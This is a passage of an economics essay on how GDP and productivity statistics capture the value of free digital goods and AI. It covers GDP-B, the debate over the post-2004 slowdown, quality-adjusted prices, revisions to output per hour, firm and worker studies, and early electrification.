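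The family gains $120, but the tutor loses $50 of income, so the economy gains $70. If the tutor could find no other work, the economy would lose $80 of value, even though the family would still prefer the chatbot. A free product that replaces a paid one can therefore leave an economy worse off, but GDP misstates the change in either case.

### Putting a value on what is free

In *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them*, Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow (2006) valued the internet by what people give up to use it, which is mostly time. Internet access made up only about 0.2% of Americans' consumer spending in 2004, but they spent around 10% of their leisure time online. A lawyer gives up more potential earnings than a cashier by spending an hour online. Goolsbee and Klenow therefore measured how much less time well-paid people spent online to estimate how strongly demand responds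 to the value of people's time, and from that the consumer surplus. The surplus came to about 2% of full income (earnings plus the value of leisure), or several thousand dollars per user, roughly ten times what they would have found from spending alone.

The time people spend using AI is a poor guide to its value. Unlike Facebook, which people use to fill an evening, chatbots are often used to finish something sooner. If a new model answers a tax question in one minute instead of ten, the user spends less time with it but benefits more.

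A second approach treats free content as barter. A television viewer watches advertisements and receives a program in return. Leonard Nakamura, Jon Samuels and Rachel Soloveichik have developed experimental accounts that record both sides of this exchange, so the content enters GDP as household consumption. In their 2017 version, *Measuring the "Free" Digital Economy within the GDP and Productivity Accounts*, US real GDP grows 1.53% a year from 2005 to 2015, instead of 1.42%. The increase is small partly because free digital content displaced free print content, such as newspapers paid for by advertising.

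Barter accounts fit easily into official statistics because they rely on actual spending. But advertisers pay for the number of people who see an advertisement, regardless of how much those viewers enjoy the content next to it. *Measuring the Impact of Free Goods on Real Household Consumption* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2020) therefore rejects advertising revenue as a substitute for measuring consumers' benefits. The barter method would assign almost no value to free AI services from a company like Anthropic, which sells no advertising, unless it counted the data that users provide.

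Online choice experiments measure the benefit of free services directly. In those that Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers published in 2019, the median American user wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year and $8,414 to give up email. The choices were hypothetical, and much of each amount reflects how hard it would be to keep a job without the service.

### GDP-B and the case of Facebook

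GDP-B turns such answers into a growth rate. Brynjolfsson, Collis, Diewert, Eggers and Fox describe two ways to calculate it. The first adds to GDP the compensation that users would need to be as well off without the free good:

*GDP-B growth = (GDP + compensation × users) in the last year ÷ (GDP + compensation × users) in the first year ÷ change in prices*

In the tutor example, the family would ask for $120 to give up the chatbot, because it could go back to the tutor and get a surplus of $60. GDP-B is then $150 + $120 = $270, which is $70 more than before and matches the true gain. If all the tutors had left the profession, the family would ask for $180 and GDP-B would show a gain of $130, so the method becomes less accurate as the old alternatives disappear.

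To value Facebook, the economists asked 2,885 American users whether they would give it up for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $1,000. They carried out the choice of one participant in 200, and checked remotely that those who took the money stayed off the site. The median user wanted $42.17 a month, or $506 a year, which comes to $102 billion across the 202 million users in 2017. Facebook didn't exist in 2003, so the calculation adds nothing to that year. Adding this value raises 2017 GDP from $19.39 trillion to $19.49 trillion, and growth over the 14 years from 28.8% to 29.5%, an increase of about 0.05 percentage points a year.

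The second method uses a reservation price, the price at which nobody would use a good. Since nobody used Facebook in 2003, economists can treat it as a good whose price was then at that level and later fell. For a new free good, the method adds

*(reservation price − value to the median user) × users ÷ about twice the first year's GDP*

with every amount in the last year's dollars. The researchers estimate a reservation price of $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars, or about $2,790 in 2017 dollars. Subtracting $506, multiplying by 202 million users and dividing by $30 trillion gives 1.54 percentage points. The GDP-B paper divides this by 14 to get its upper figure of 0.11 points a year. With compounding, the addition is closer to 0.09.

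The choice of reservation price strongly affects the result.

| Reservation price (2003 dollars) | How the researchers got it | Growth a year, 2003–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Official real GDP | 1.83% |
| $780 | Twice the median value, a cautious rule of thumb | 1.84% |
| $2,152 | A straight line through the answers, without the $1 and $1,000 offers | 1.91% |
| $8,126 | The same line with those two offers included | 2.20% |

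The estimated additions range from 0.01 to 0.37 points, mainly because they differ in how they treat the more than a fifth of users who refused $1,000. The first method needs no reservation price, so its estimate of 0.05 points is more dependable.

The paper also estimates that smartphone cameras added about 0.63 points a year to welfare growth. That is much more than its estimate for Facebook, but it comes from a laboratory experiment at a Dutch university, and a national estimate would need a representative sample.

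*Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), a post on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, objects that GDP-B values only some goods. Every product gives its buyers some surplus, and for some products that surplus may be shrinking. Valuing only the successful new products will therefore always produce a growth rate above the official one. The GDP-B economists answer that older household activities, such as cooking, have probably changed much less than digital ones. That is plausible for cooking, but less so for products that compete with digital goods, such as local newspapers and cinemas.

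### Could hidden benefits explain the slowdown after 2004?

In the 2010s, some economists suggested that official statistics were missing growth from free digital goods. US output per hour had grown by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, but by only 1.3% a year from then until 2015, just as smartphones and social media spread. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, Chad Syverson (2017) calculated how much output the statistics would have to be missing to explain the slowdown. A loss of 1.5 points a year over nearly 11 years compounds to about 17%. With GDP at about $18 trillion in 2015, the missing output would have been around $3 trillion, or more than $9,000 for every American.

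Syverson then compared this sum with estimates of the surplus from internet technologies. The largest estimate, far above the others, was less than a third of the sum. The slowdown also occurred in dozens of countries, and its size was unrelated to how much each country produced or used digital technology. For measurement errors in the industries that make and service that technology to explain even a modest share of the missing output, those industries' true growth must have been several times what statisticians recorded.

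The last test compares GDP with gross domestic income (GDI), the same total calculated from incomes. If companies paid engineers to make products that they gave away, the engineers' wages would count toward GDI, but there would be no sales to count toward GDP, so GDI would rise above GDP. US GDI did exceed GDP on average after 2004, but the gap opened before the slowdown began and came from unusually high profits, not wages.

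The same test can be applied to AI. Real GDI grew at an annual rate of 4.4% and real GDP at 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 2.3% and 2.2% in the second quarter, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Income is not outgrowing output by more than the ordinary errors in the two figures. This is weak evidence, because statisticians already count most of the work of building AI models as investment, which is included in both GDI and GDP.

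In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They accepted that official price indexes missed much of the improvement in computers and other hardware, but found that correcting the labor productivity data made the slowdown worse. The indexes also missed improvements before 2004, when the United States made more of its own hardware, so errors of the same size had a larger effect on overall growth. Suppose, for example, that the indexes understated real growth in computer production by 10 percentage points a year when computers made up 3% of domestic output. Measured overall growth would be 0.3 points too low. If the error later grew to 15 points but computers shrank to 1% of output, measured growth would be only 0.15 points too low. Correcting both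 periods would raise growth more in the earlier one, making the slowdown larger.

They also argued that the benefits of Google searches and Facebook arise mostly outside the market. Someone who finds a restaurant faster on a phone uses her own free time better, but the restaurant's workers produce no more per hour. They estimated that these gains were too small to make up for what people lost from slower productivity growth.

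The later choice experiments weaken Syverson's second argument. If 200 million Americans each valued search engines at the 2019 median of $17,530 a year, the total would be $3.5 trillion, more than all of the missing output. However, Google and email were already popular in 2004, and a benefit that people had both before and after the slowdown began cannot explain it. Hidden benefits would have had to add 1.5 percentage points more to annual growth after 2004 than before. At the GDP-B paper's rates, that would have taken 14 to 30 new products as valuable as Facebook. Smartphone cameras would cover about 40% of the gap if the Dutch estimate held for the whole United States, but that comparison leaves out the hidden benefits of the earlier period, when mobile phones and the web were new.

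The GDP-B economists mostly concede the narrower point that GDP measures production, which is why they want a second measure beside it. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf object that no market output corresponds to the benefits of free digital goods. In response, the GDP-B economists cite Paul Schreyer, the OECD's director of statistics, who suggests that households combine these goods with their own time and devices to produce leisure services for themselves. Both sides could therefore be right, with slow productivity growth in businesses and faster growth in what people produce at home.

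### Missing leisure and wrong prices

The term "mismeasurement" is often used for two different things. GDP omits the pleasure a student gets from writing song lyrics with a chatbot, but it was never meant to include it. If a $20 subscription improves greatly and the price index does not change, however, real GDP is understated, because statisticians are supposed to count better quality as more output. They calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. Suppose households spend $1 million on AI in each of two years, and the second year's models do twice as much for the same fee. Real output should double, but without a quality adjustment it stays flat.

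For AI that businesses buy, this second error mostly cancels out of total GDP. Suppose an AI company sells a law firm $100 of tokens a year, and the firm sells $1,000 of legal work. Later, the tokens do twice as much for the same price.

| Real output in the second year | Price index misses the improvement | Price index includes it |
|---|---|---|
| AI company's output | $100 | $200 |
| Law firm's output minus its AI input | $900 | $800 |
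| **GDP** | **$1,000** | **$1,000** |

When a law firm buys AI services, a poor price index for those services makes the AI company look less productive and the law firm more productive, but total real GDP doesn't change. The price index for the law firm's own services matters more. If AI lets the firm produce better contracts at the same fee, real GDP should rise, but the official figure will rise only if statisticians notice the improvement. Coyle and Poquiz make this point about healthcare, where official figures often rely on costs or revenue and so can miss a more accurate diagnosis.

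The error affects total GDP when the buyer is a household or a foreigner, and its size depends on the share of GDP that such sales make up. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 0.3% of GDP at an annual rate. If all their sales went to households and foreigners, and statisticians missed a yearly doubling in the work a dollar buys, official growth would be too low by about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year. The actual error is probably well below that because American firms buy much of the total, although faster improvement or rapid growth in exports would raise it.

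Statistical agencies know how to adjust prices for quality, but they do it unevenly. BEA adjusts the price index for packaged software and has begun to use quality-adjusted prices for cloud computing, according to Highfill and colleagues. The US price index for smartphones had no such adjustment until January 2018, a decade after the first iPhone. The usual method estimates what each feature of a product is worth. It works best for products with stable features, such as cars, and less well for AI services, which change every few months.

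### The AI surplus as a share of GDP

US GDP passed $31 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to VNBIS's *U.S. Economy in Q3 2025* (2026). If it has grown by 5% or 6% in current dollars since then, it is now about $33 trillion. The table compares estimates of AI's value with that figure. Every row except the last uses the March 2026 survey.

| How to value a year of AI for US users | Total | Share of GDP |
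|---|---|---|
| Every user at the median compensation | $16 billion | 0.05% |
| Every user at the $20 price of a standard plan | $28 billion | 0.08% |
| Mean compensation, counting nobody above $200 | $89 billion | 0.3% |
| Mean compensation, counting nobody above $500 | $172 billion | 0.5% |
| Mean compensation, counting nobody above $1,000 | $279 billion | 0.8% |
| The $500 version in July 2026 | $183 billion | 0.55% |

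Coyle and Poquiz mention the price of the paid service as one possible stand-in for the value of the free one. This price overstates what most users would pay, since they have chosen not to subscribe, but it leaves out the large values that heavy users report.

The surplus rose by $67 billion, or 0.2% of GDP, between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the published estimates. With the more accurate count of users in the summer of 2025, the rise is closer to $50 billion, or 0.15%. Adding AI to GDP the way GDP-B adds Facebook would therefore raise annual growth by 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, compared with current growth of 2.1% in output per hour. The surplus would have to grow by about $330 billion a year, five times as fast as it does now, for hidden AI benefits to make up for a productivity shortfall of one percentage point a year.

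At the median valuation, AI was worth about 0.05% of GDP in March 2026, a tenth of Facebook's 2017 share (0.53%). The mean valuation of AI, 0.55% of GDP, isn't comparable with the Facebook figure, which values every user at the median to stop extreme answers from dominating. Mixing the two methods makes AI appear to have reached Facebook's share in less than four years instead of thirteen. Even if real stakes raised the AI answers 3.5-fold, as Collis's team found for Facebook, the median value of AI would be about a third of Facebook's share.

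These percentages measure the surplus, but adding it to GDP would count some benefits twice. About half of AI users use AI for work. If a self-employed accountant completes more tax returns with a chatbot, GDP already includes the extra returns, and the sum she would want for giving up the chatbot includes the income from them. The overlap is probably smaller for employees, because AI may make their work easier without raising their pay.

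### AI in official statistics

Highfill and colleagues note that the detailed tables behind US GDP have no product category that contains only AI, though they distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking. They propose a satellite account, which follows the rules of GDP but regroups the statistics around one subject. BEA already publishes one for the digital economy, which made up 10% of US GDP in 2022. An AI version would have to separate AI's share from broader categories such as chips, software, data services and research. Arora (2026), BEA's director, promised in June to release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, from Britain's Office for National Statistics, describes the office's similar work.

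Such accounts would show how much AI the country produces but would still leave out the value of free use. Their production figures also need careful interpretation. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output. Gross output is total sales, including sales to other businesses, so it counts the $25 licence in BEA's code generator example twice.

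The international rules for national accounts changed in 2025. Coyle and Poquiz report that the new System of National Accounts lists AI as a distinct type of software and recommends that countries record data as an asset, valued at the cost of producing it. They point out that this cost may be a poor measure of what the data are worth, since their value rises as the models trained on them improve. They also want agencies to track which AI services firms buy and how people divide their time between tasks. Current business surveys usually record only whether a firm uses AI.

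BEA's economists have tried to detect AI indirectly. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* finds in its main model that AI raises productivity and lets industries use fewer inputs. The results become less robust when the researchers change their assumption about when AI became widespread.

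## Productivity statistics and studies of firms

GDP is also used to calculate labor productivity, the official measure of output per hour worked. An effect of AI on the wider economy should eventually appear in this measure. US output per hour was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated the rise at 2.1%, then revised it upward on December 8. Economists disagree about how much of this growth comes from AI, and the figures are too noisy to settle the matter.

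### How statisticians compute output per hour

The Bureau calculates productivity from other data. It starts from GDP, removes the output of government, nonprofit institutions and households, and divides an index of what is left by an index of hours worked. The headline figure also leaves out farms and covers about 76% of GDP. Most of the data on hours come from a monthly survey of employers. The Bureau subtracts paid leave, adds off-the-clock work, and estimates the hours of the self-employed from a household survey.

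The August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) lists output at 127.1 and hours at 105.9 for the second quarter of 2026, with 2017 as 100. Dividing output by hours gives a productivity index of 120.0, up from 119.6 in the first quarter. The Bureau reports this rise of about 0.35% as 1.4%, the growth that would result if productivity rose at the same rate for a year.

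Annualizing also magnifies mistakes. If statisticians revise one quarter's output up by 0.1%, annualized productivity growth rises by 0.4 percentage points. In December, a change of about 0.3% in the estimated level of output raised third-quarter growth from 3.6% to 4.9%.

| Quarter | First estimate of annualized growth | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
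| Q1 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3%, then 0.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) published the first of these figures in January, along with year-on-year growth of 1.9%, which it has since raised to 2.5%. Quartz (2026) reported that the figure for the first quarter of 2026 was cut in June because of lower output. By August, newer data had reversed the cut to output and returned the figure to 0.8%. The September edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026) still listed the second quarter at 1.4%.

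Estimates of hours worked are also revised. In the March edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the Bureau lowered hours worked in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025, after its yearly correction of the payroll survey, and left output unchanged. This raised estimated productivity growth for 2024 from 2.8% to 3.0%. Britain's statistics office has recently adopted a new way of estimating hours, which shows faster productivity growth than its old household survey did (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026, *Q3 2026*). On the new method, British output per hour rose 2.5% in the year to the third quarter.

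### How large an AI effect would have to be

Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, annualized growth in US output per hour ranged from −0.9% to 5.2%. It averaged 2.1%, and a typical quarter differed from that average by about 2 percentage points (one standard deviation). If these differences are independent, the average of four quarters has a typical error of 2/√4, or about 1 point. A change in that average has to be about 2 points, twice the typical error, to stand out from chance.

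| Quarters of data | Rise in annual growth that would stand out |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 points |
| 8 | 1.4 points |
| 16 | 1.0 point |
| 40 | 0.6 points |
| 130 | 0.35 points |

Workers' reports of the time they save imply that AI has recently added 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. By this test, an effect of that size would take about three decades to detect, while an effect of 1.5 points would be visible within two years.

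The table is only a rough guide. Annual growth was steadier in 2024–2026 than the calculation assumes, because the first quarter was weak every year and stronger quarters partly offset it. Over a longer period, annual growth was less steady, with −1.5% in 2022 and 3.0% in 2024. The test also assumes we know how fast productivity would have grown without AI, which nobody does.

### The dispute over 2025 and 2026

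In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade, and that investments in AI were beginning to pay off. The Bureau's March figures partly supported his estimate. Output per hour in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.8% higher than a year before, but average productivity for 2025 was only 2.2% above the average for 2024. By August, the Bureau had revised these figures to 2.5% and 2.1%.

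The same data changed other economists' minds. Imas first wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains from AI were not yet visible in national statistics, but concluded in a March 2026 update that they were beginning to be. He also reports that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, had come to agree with Brynjolfsson. Furman calculated that productivity was 2.2% above the level the Congressional Budget Office had forecast just before the pandemic. The Bureau's later downward revision for the last quarter of 2025 lowers that level by about 0.3%, leaving most of the gap.

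How unusual recent productivity growth looks depends on the starting year. Output per hour has grown 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.1% since 1947. It grew 2.4% a year from 2023 to 2025, but only 1.5% a year from 2021 to 2025, because that period is measured from 2020, when many low-paid service workers were out of work and average output per hour was therefore higher. Even the 2.4% rate is only 0.9 points above the previous cycle's. Over twelve quarters, growth would have to rise by about 1.2 points to be distinguishable from chance, so this acceleration could be chance.

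Other economists accept the acceleration and explain it without AI use. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports Federal Reserve research that credits much of the recent improvement to higher investment and heavier use of equipment and labor. Such studies rely on growth accounting, which splits growth in output per hour into parts:

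*growth in output per hour = effect of more capital per hour + effect of a more skilled workforce + growth in total factor productivity*

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth that remains after economists account for equipment and labor. It includes the effect of new technology, but it also rises when firms work their machines and staff harder. Suppose output per hour grows by 2.4%. Capital per hour grows by 3% and accounts for 40% of costs, so it contributes 1.2 points. Better skills add 0.2 points, which leaves 1.0 for TFP. If harder use of staff and machines explains 0.6 of that, 0.4 points remain for all new methods in the economy, including AI.

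AI can add to this sum through capital per hour, as when a cloud company installs new chips, or through TFP, as when a lawyer uses a chatbot to draft contracts faster. An economist who attributes productivity growth to investment may therefore still be describing an AI boom, but one that comes more from building AI than from using it. The competing explanations lead to different forecasts.

| Explanation | Where growth should be fastest | What should happen next |
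|---|---|---|
| Workers get more done with AI | Firms and industries that use AI most | Growth continues even if data-center building slows |
| Data-center investment | Industries that build, own or rent out computing | Growth fades when building slows |
| Business cycle | Firms whose sales have outrun their hiring | Firms hire, and growth falls back |
| A changing workforce | Firms whose mix of workers has changed | A slow drift unrelated to AI use |

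Data centers can raise average productivity because they need few workers for the output they produce. If 1,000 hours of ordinary work produce $100 each and ten hours of data center work produce $500 each, the average is about $104 an hour, though no worker has become faster. The business cycle can also raise productivity, because sales can grow before firms hire. A restaurant that serves 110 dinners with the staff who used to serve 100 has 10% higher output per hour until it hires someone.

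Changes in who works can have a similar effect. A team of eight senior staff who each produce $120 an hour and two juniors who each produce $60 averages $108. If the juniors leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises by 11%. According to Wells, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to that of experienced workers. Whether that counts as an AI effect depends on whether AI now does the juniors' work. Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Jack Taylor of the Richmond Fed emphasize workers' ages instead, and expect productivity growth to pick up as today's younger workers reach their late thirties and early forties.

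The business cycle looks like the weakest of these explanations, at least on its own. Output rose by about 5.5% over 2024 and 2025 while hours rose by 0.3%, and payrolls grew by only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026. Two years is a long time for firms to raise output by working the same staff harder. The other three explanations are compatible with strong output and weak hiring.

Industry figures don't yet separate the AI explanation from the alternatives either. In manufacturing, which relies less on office work, output per hour rose 0.9% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% for nonfarm business as a whole. That fits the AI explanation, but manufacturing productivity had already grown by only 0.1% a year between 2007 and 2019.

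### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson also has to explain why gains took several years to appear. His explanation is the J-curve, which he, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in a 2021 paper. Statisticians don't count firms' work on training and new procedures as output, so the error in measured growth depends on whether this uncounted investment is rising or falling.

A hypothetical firm's staff work 1,000 hours a year, and each hour is worth $100 of output. The firm spends 100 hours redesigning its procedures in each of the first two years and 50 hours in the third. Every $100 of redesign work raises annual output by $30, starting the following year.

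| Year | Measured output per hour | Growth | Output per hour including redesign | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | | $100 | |
| 1 | $90 | −10% | $100 | 0% |
| 2 | $93 | 3.3% | $103 | 3.0% |
| 3 | $101 | 8.6% | $106 | 2.9% |
| 4 | $107.50 | 6.4% | $107.50 | 1.4% |
| 5 | $107.50 | 0% | $107.50 | 0% |

Measured growth is too low in the first year, when the firm starts to invest. It is nearly right in the second, when hidden investment stays the same, and far too high in the third and fourth, when staff return to ordinary work. Someone who took the 8.6% as the firm's new trend would be badly wrong two years later. For computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting this kind of investment makes US TFP 15.9% higher than its official level.

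The hypothesis is hard to disprove with growth figures, because its defenders can treat weak growth as the dip and strong growth as the recovery. Data from inside firms could provide clearer evidence against it. One such finding would be that firms that adopted AI in 2023 are no more productive by 2027 than similar firms that waited. Another would be that few firms have spent much time on training and redesign, which would leave little hidden investment to raise productivity later. Imas cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which only 36% of workers felt properly trained to use AI, which suggests that many employers had barely started this work.

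### What executives report

The 2026 working paper *Firm Data on AI* has the broadest evidence from companies, a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Just under 70% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had had no effect on productivity, and over 90% said the same of employment, according to Wells. Assuming only firms that use AI could see a productivity effect, about one in six of them reported one. A small share can still matter in the aggregate. If the 11% of firms with an effect all gained 5%, average productivity across firms of equal size would rise by 0.55%.

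Wells suggests the J-curve may help explain the executives' disappointing answers. But firms in the curve's dip should be getting less done, and most of these executives reported no change. Either the dip is too small for them to notice, or most firms have not yet changed enough to enter it.

In a study summarized by Imas, Salomé Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 corporate finance chiefs and other executives. The answers implied that AI raised revenue per worker in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives believed the gains were much larger than their own revenue figures implied, and they expected the effect to roughly double in 2026.

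The national figures do not clearly support that forecast. Total growth was 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If AI added about 0.6 points to growth in 2025 and 1.2 in 2026, growth from other sources would have had to slow by about 0.7 points. That may have happened, or the executives may have been too optimistic.

### Danish workers

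Self-reports can be inaccurate, so the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to Danish government records of pay and hours. Their sample covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect. They used difference-in-differences, which here means comparing the change in pay among people who adopted chatbots with the change among people who did not. If pay rose by 5% over two years for both adopters and similar non-adopters, the estimated effect is zero.

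The estimates were close to zero for earnings, hours and wages, and precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. AI use was nonetheless widespread. At workplaces that provided chatbots and training, 93% of workers had used AI for their job, 28% used it daily and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. About 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output.

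The study is strong evidence about pay but weaker evidence about productivity, which it does not measure. American users in the Bick survey said they saved 5.4% of their work hours. If employers passed on a third of such a gain, pay would rise by 1.8%, which is consistent with the Danish data. Employers could also have kept the whole gain, or workers could have rested in the time they saved. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work.

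### Experiments on particular tasks

Experiments find much larger effects. Imas reviews nineteen studies of particular jobs and tasks, most of which found that AI helped. The table shows some of these studies.

| Who took part | Comparison | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5,172 customer-support agents | Staff who got an AI assistant earlier or later | 14–15% more issues resolved per hour, 30–35% for the least experienced |
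| Nearly 5,000 software developers at three companies | Random access to a coding assistant | 26% more completed code changes, but a lower share of successful builds |
| 758 consultants | Random access to GPT-4 | 25% faster on tasks that suited it, but 19 points worse on one that did not |
| 105,934 Swedish women having mammograms | Random choice of AI-supported or standard reading | 44% fewer readings by radiologists, 29% more cancers found |
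| 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs | Random access to an AI business adviser | No average change in revenue or profit |

Wells describes an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which professionals with ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40% less time, and the quality of their work rose by 18%. The best-known exception to such gains is a 2025 trial in which AI slowed programmers down.

The Kenyan experiment is the closest of these to what productivity statistics measure, because its outcome was the performance of a whole business. Its average result hid the fact that businesses already doing well improved by about 15%, while weak ones did 8% to 10% worse. Most of the other studies measure only individual tasks, where gains are easiest to find. All of them tested tools that are now out of date, so they provide little evidence of how much current agents can do, but they remain useful for seeing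 what happens to gains outside the laboratory.

### Why gains on tasks shrink

Suppose a coding assistant makes programmers 26% faster at writing code. The table shows how that gain would affect a made-up software company and then the wider economy.

| Step | Remaining gain in output per hour |
|---|---|
| Writing code goes 26% faster | 26% |
| Programmers spend 40% of their week writing code | 9.0% |
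| A third of the saved time goes on reviewing extra code | 5.8% |
| Programmers work 30% of the company's hours | 1.7% |
| Half of software companies use the assistant | 0.8% |
| Software companies employ 5% of workers | 0.04% |

The national gain is about one six-hundredth of the laboratory gain, though neither is exaggerated. A large national effect therefore requires gains in many occupations at once, or tools that do most of a job instead of one part of it.

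Other losses are hard to fit into the table. Researchers usually train participants and tell them to use the tool, while ordinary workers may use it badly or for the wrong tasks. Extra output can also be worth less than it appears. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new books released tripled between 2022 and 2025, while their average quality fell. Some gains are taken from rivals, which may explain part of the 16% increase in sales that one group of field experiments found from customer-service chatbots. When AI makes one kind of work much cheaper, people tend to spend a smaller share of their income on it, so services with slow productivity growth, such as nursing and childcare, count for more in the average. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease.

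Acemoglu used reasoning of this kind in 2024 to predict that AI would raise US TFP by less than 0.55% over ten years. Alexander Arnon of the Wharton School expects a gain of 1.5% by 2035. Workers' reported time savings imply a gain of about 1.8% already. Workers probably overestimate their savings, which would explain some of the difference, but Acemoglu also based his forecast on the kinds of tasks models could do in 2024, and agents have since taken on much longer ones.

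Adding up savings on existing tasks can also miss the largest possible gains. If AI leads to a new drug or a better battery, experiments that measure time savings would miss the benefit. Imas expects productivity growth to rise partly because of AI's effect on research.

### Consumer data and productivity side by side

The consumer data in earlier sections overlap with the productivity figures for only a few years. The table shows two of the more precisely dated consumer series alongside US output per hour. The productivity figures are as of August 2026, with the last two quarters updated where newer figures exist.

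| Quarter | US adults under 65 using generative AI | ChatGPT weekly users, worldwide | Output per hour, annualized quarterly growth | Output per hour, growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6% | | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Q4 2024 | | | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Q1 2025 | 48% | | −0.9% | 2.0% |
| Q2 2025 | | | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Q3 2025 | 55% | 700 million | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| Q4 2025 | 55.9% | | 1.6% | 2.5% |
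| Q1 2026 | | 900 million | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8% | | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Q3 2026 | | 1.2 billion | 4.9% | 2.4% |

There is no detectable sign that AI use leads productivity growth. AI use rose throughout, while annual productivity growth moved between 2.0% and 2.9% with no trend. Because AI use has only risen, it has no turning points that could have predicted those in productivity growth. The level of productivity also rose over these two years and would correlate closely with AI use, but so would almost anything else that grows over time. A useful test has to compare changes in growth rates.

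AI use rose by 7 points between February and August 2025, and productivity surged in the same two quarters. Use rose by another 6 points between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, but productivity stayed weak until it jumped in the third quarter. The first episode suggests that productivity rises along with AI use, and the second that it follows about a quarter later. Both patterns may be coincidence, since a single wave of the AI survey can be off by 2 points and the Bureau may yet revise the third-quarter jump.

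Testing more combinations of series and leads would make a false discovery more likely. With nine quarters of data and a lead of one quarter, a researcher has eight pairs of observations, and a correlation would need to exceed about 0.7 to pass the usual 5% significance test. Two consumer series, two measures of productivity growth and five leads, from zero to four quarters, make 20 combinations. If none of them reflected a real relationship and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass.

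Monthly card records would not help much, because data on output per hour come out quarterly and ChatGPT has existed for only fifteen full quarters. In Britain, the number of personal AI subscribers doubles every year, while annual growth in output per hour slowed from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 2.5% a year later. A swing of that size would hide an effect of a few tenths of a point, so the slowdown doesn't show that subscriptions are unrelated to productivity. Even if AI's contribution in the United States doubled to 0.7 points a year, the test used earlier would need about eight years of data to detect it.

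## Whether adoption came before productivity in earlier technologies

ChatGPT is too young to show whether a rise in AI use comes before a rise in productivity, but older technologies have longer records. US productivity growth picked up 36 years after a factory first ran on an electric motor and 14 years after IBM launched its personal computer. It did not pick up for at least 12 years after the first iPhone.

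### Electric motors

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, Thomas Edison's company opened the first commercial central power station in the United States in 1882. A manufacturer probably first used electricity to drive machines a year later. Around 1900, steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power for factory machinery. Electric motors supplied just over half by 1919 and nearly 80% by 1929.

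The productivity gains came late and then quickly. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) gives an index of manufacturing output per hour that grew by about 1.1% a year from 1909 to 1919 and 5.6% a year over the next decade. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports a similar break in manufacturing TFP growth, from 0.2% a year to 5.3%. Paul David had drawn attention to this delay in 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity.

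The design of factories helps explain the delay. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a shaft that ran the length of the ceiling. Belts connected the shaft to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to it, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they divided the machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor, and finally they gave every machine its own motor. Since wires can run anywhere, owners could then build light, single-story plants and arrange the machines in the order of the work, which moved materials through much faster.

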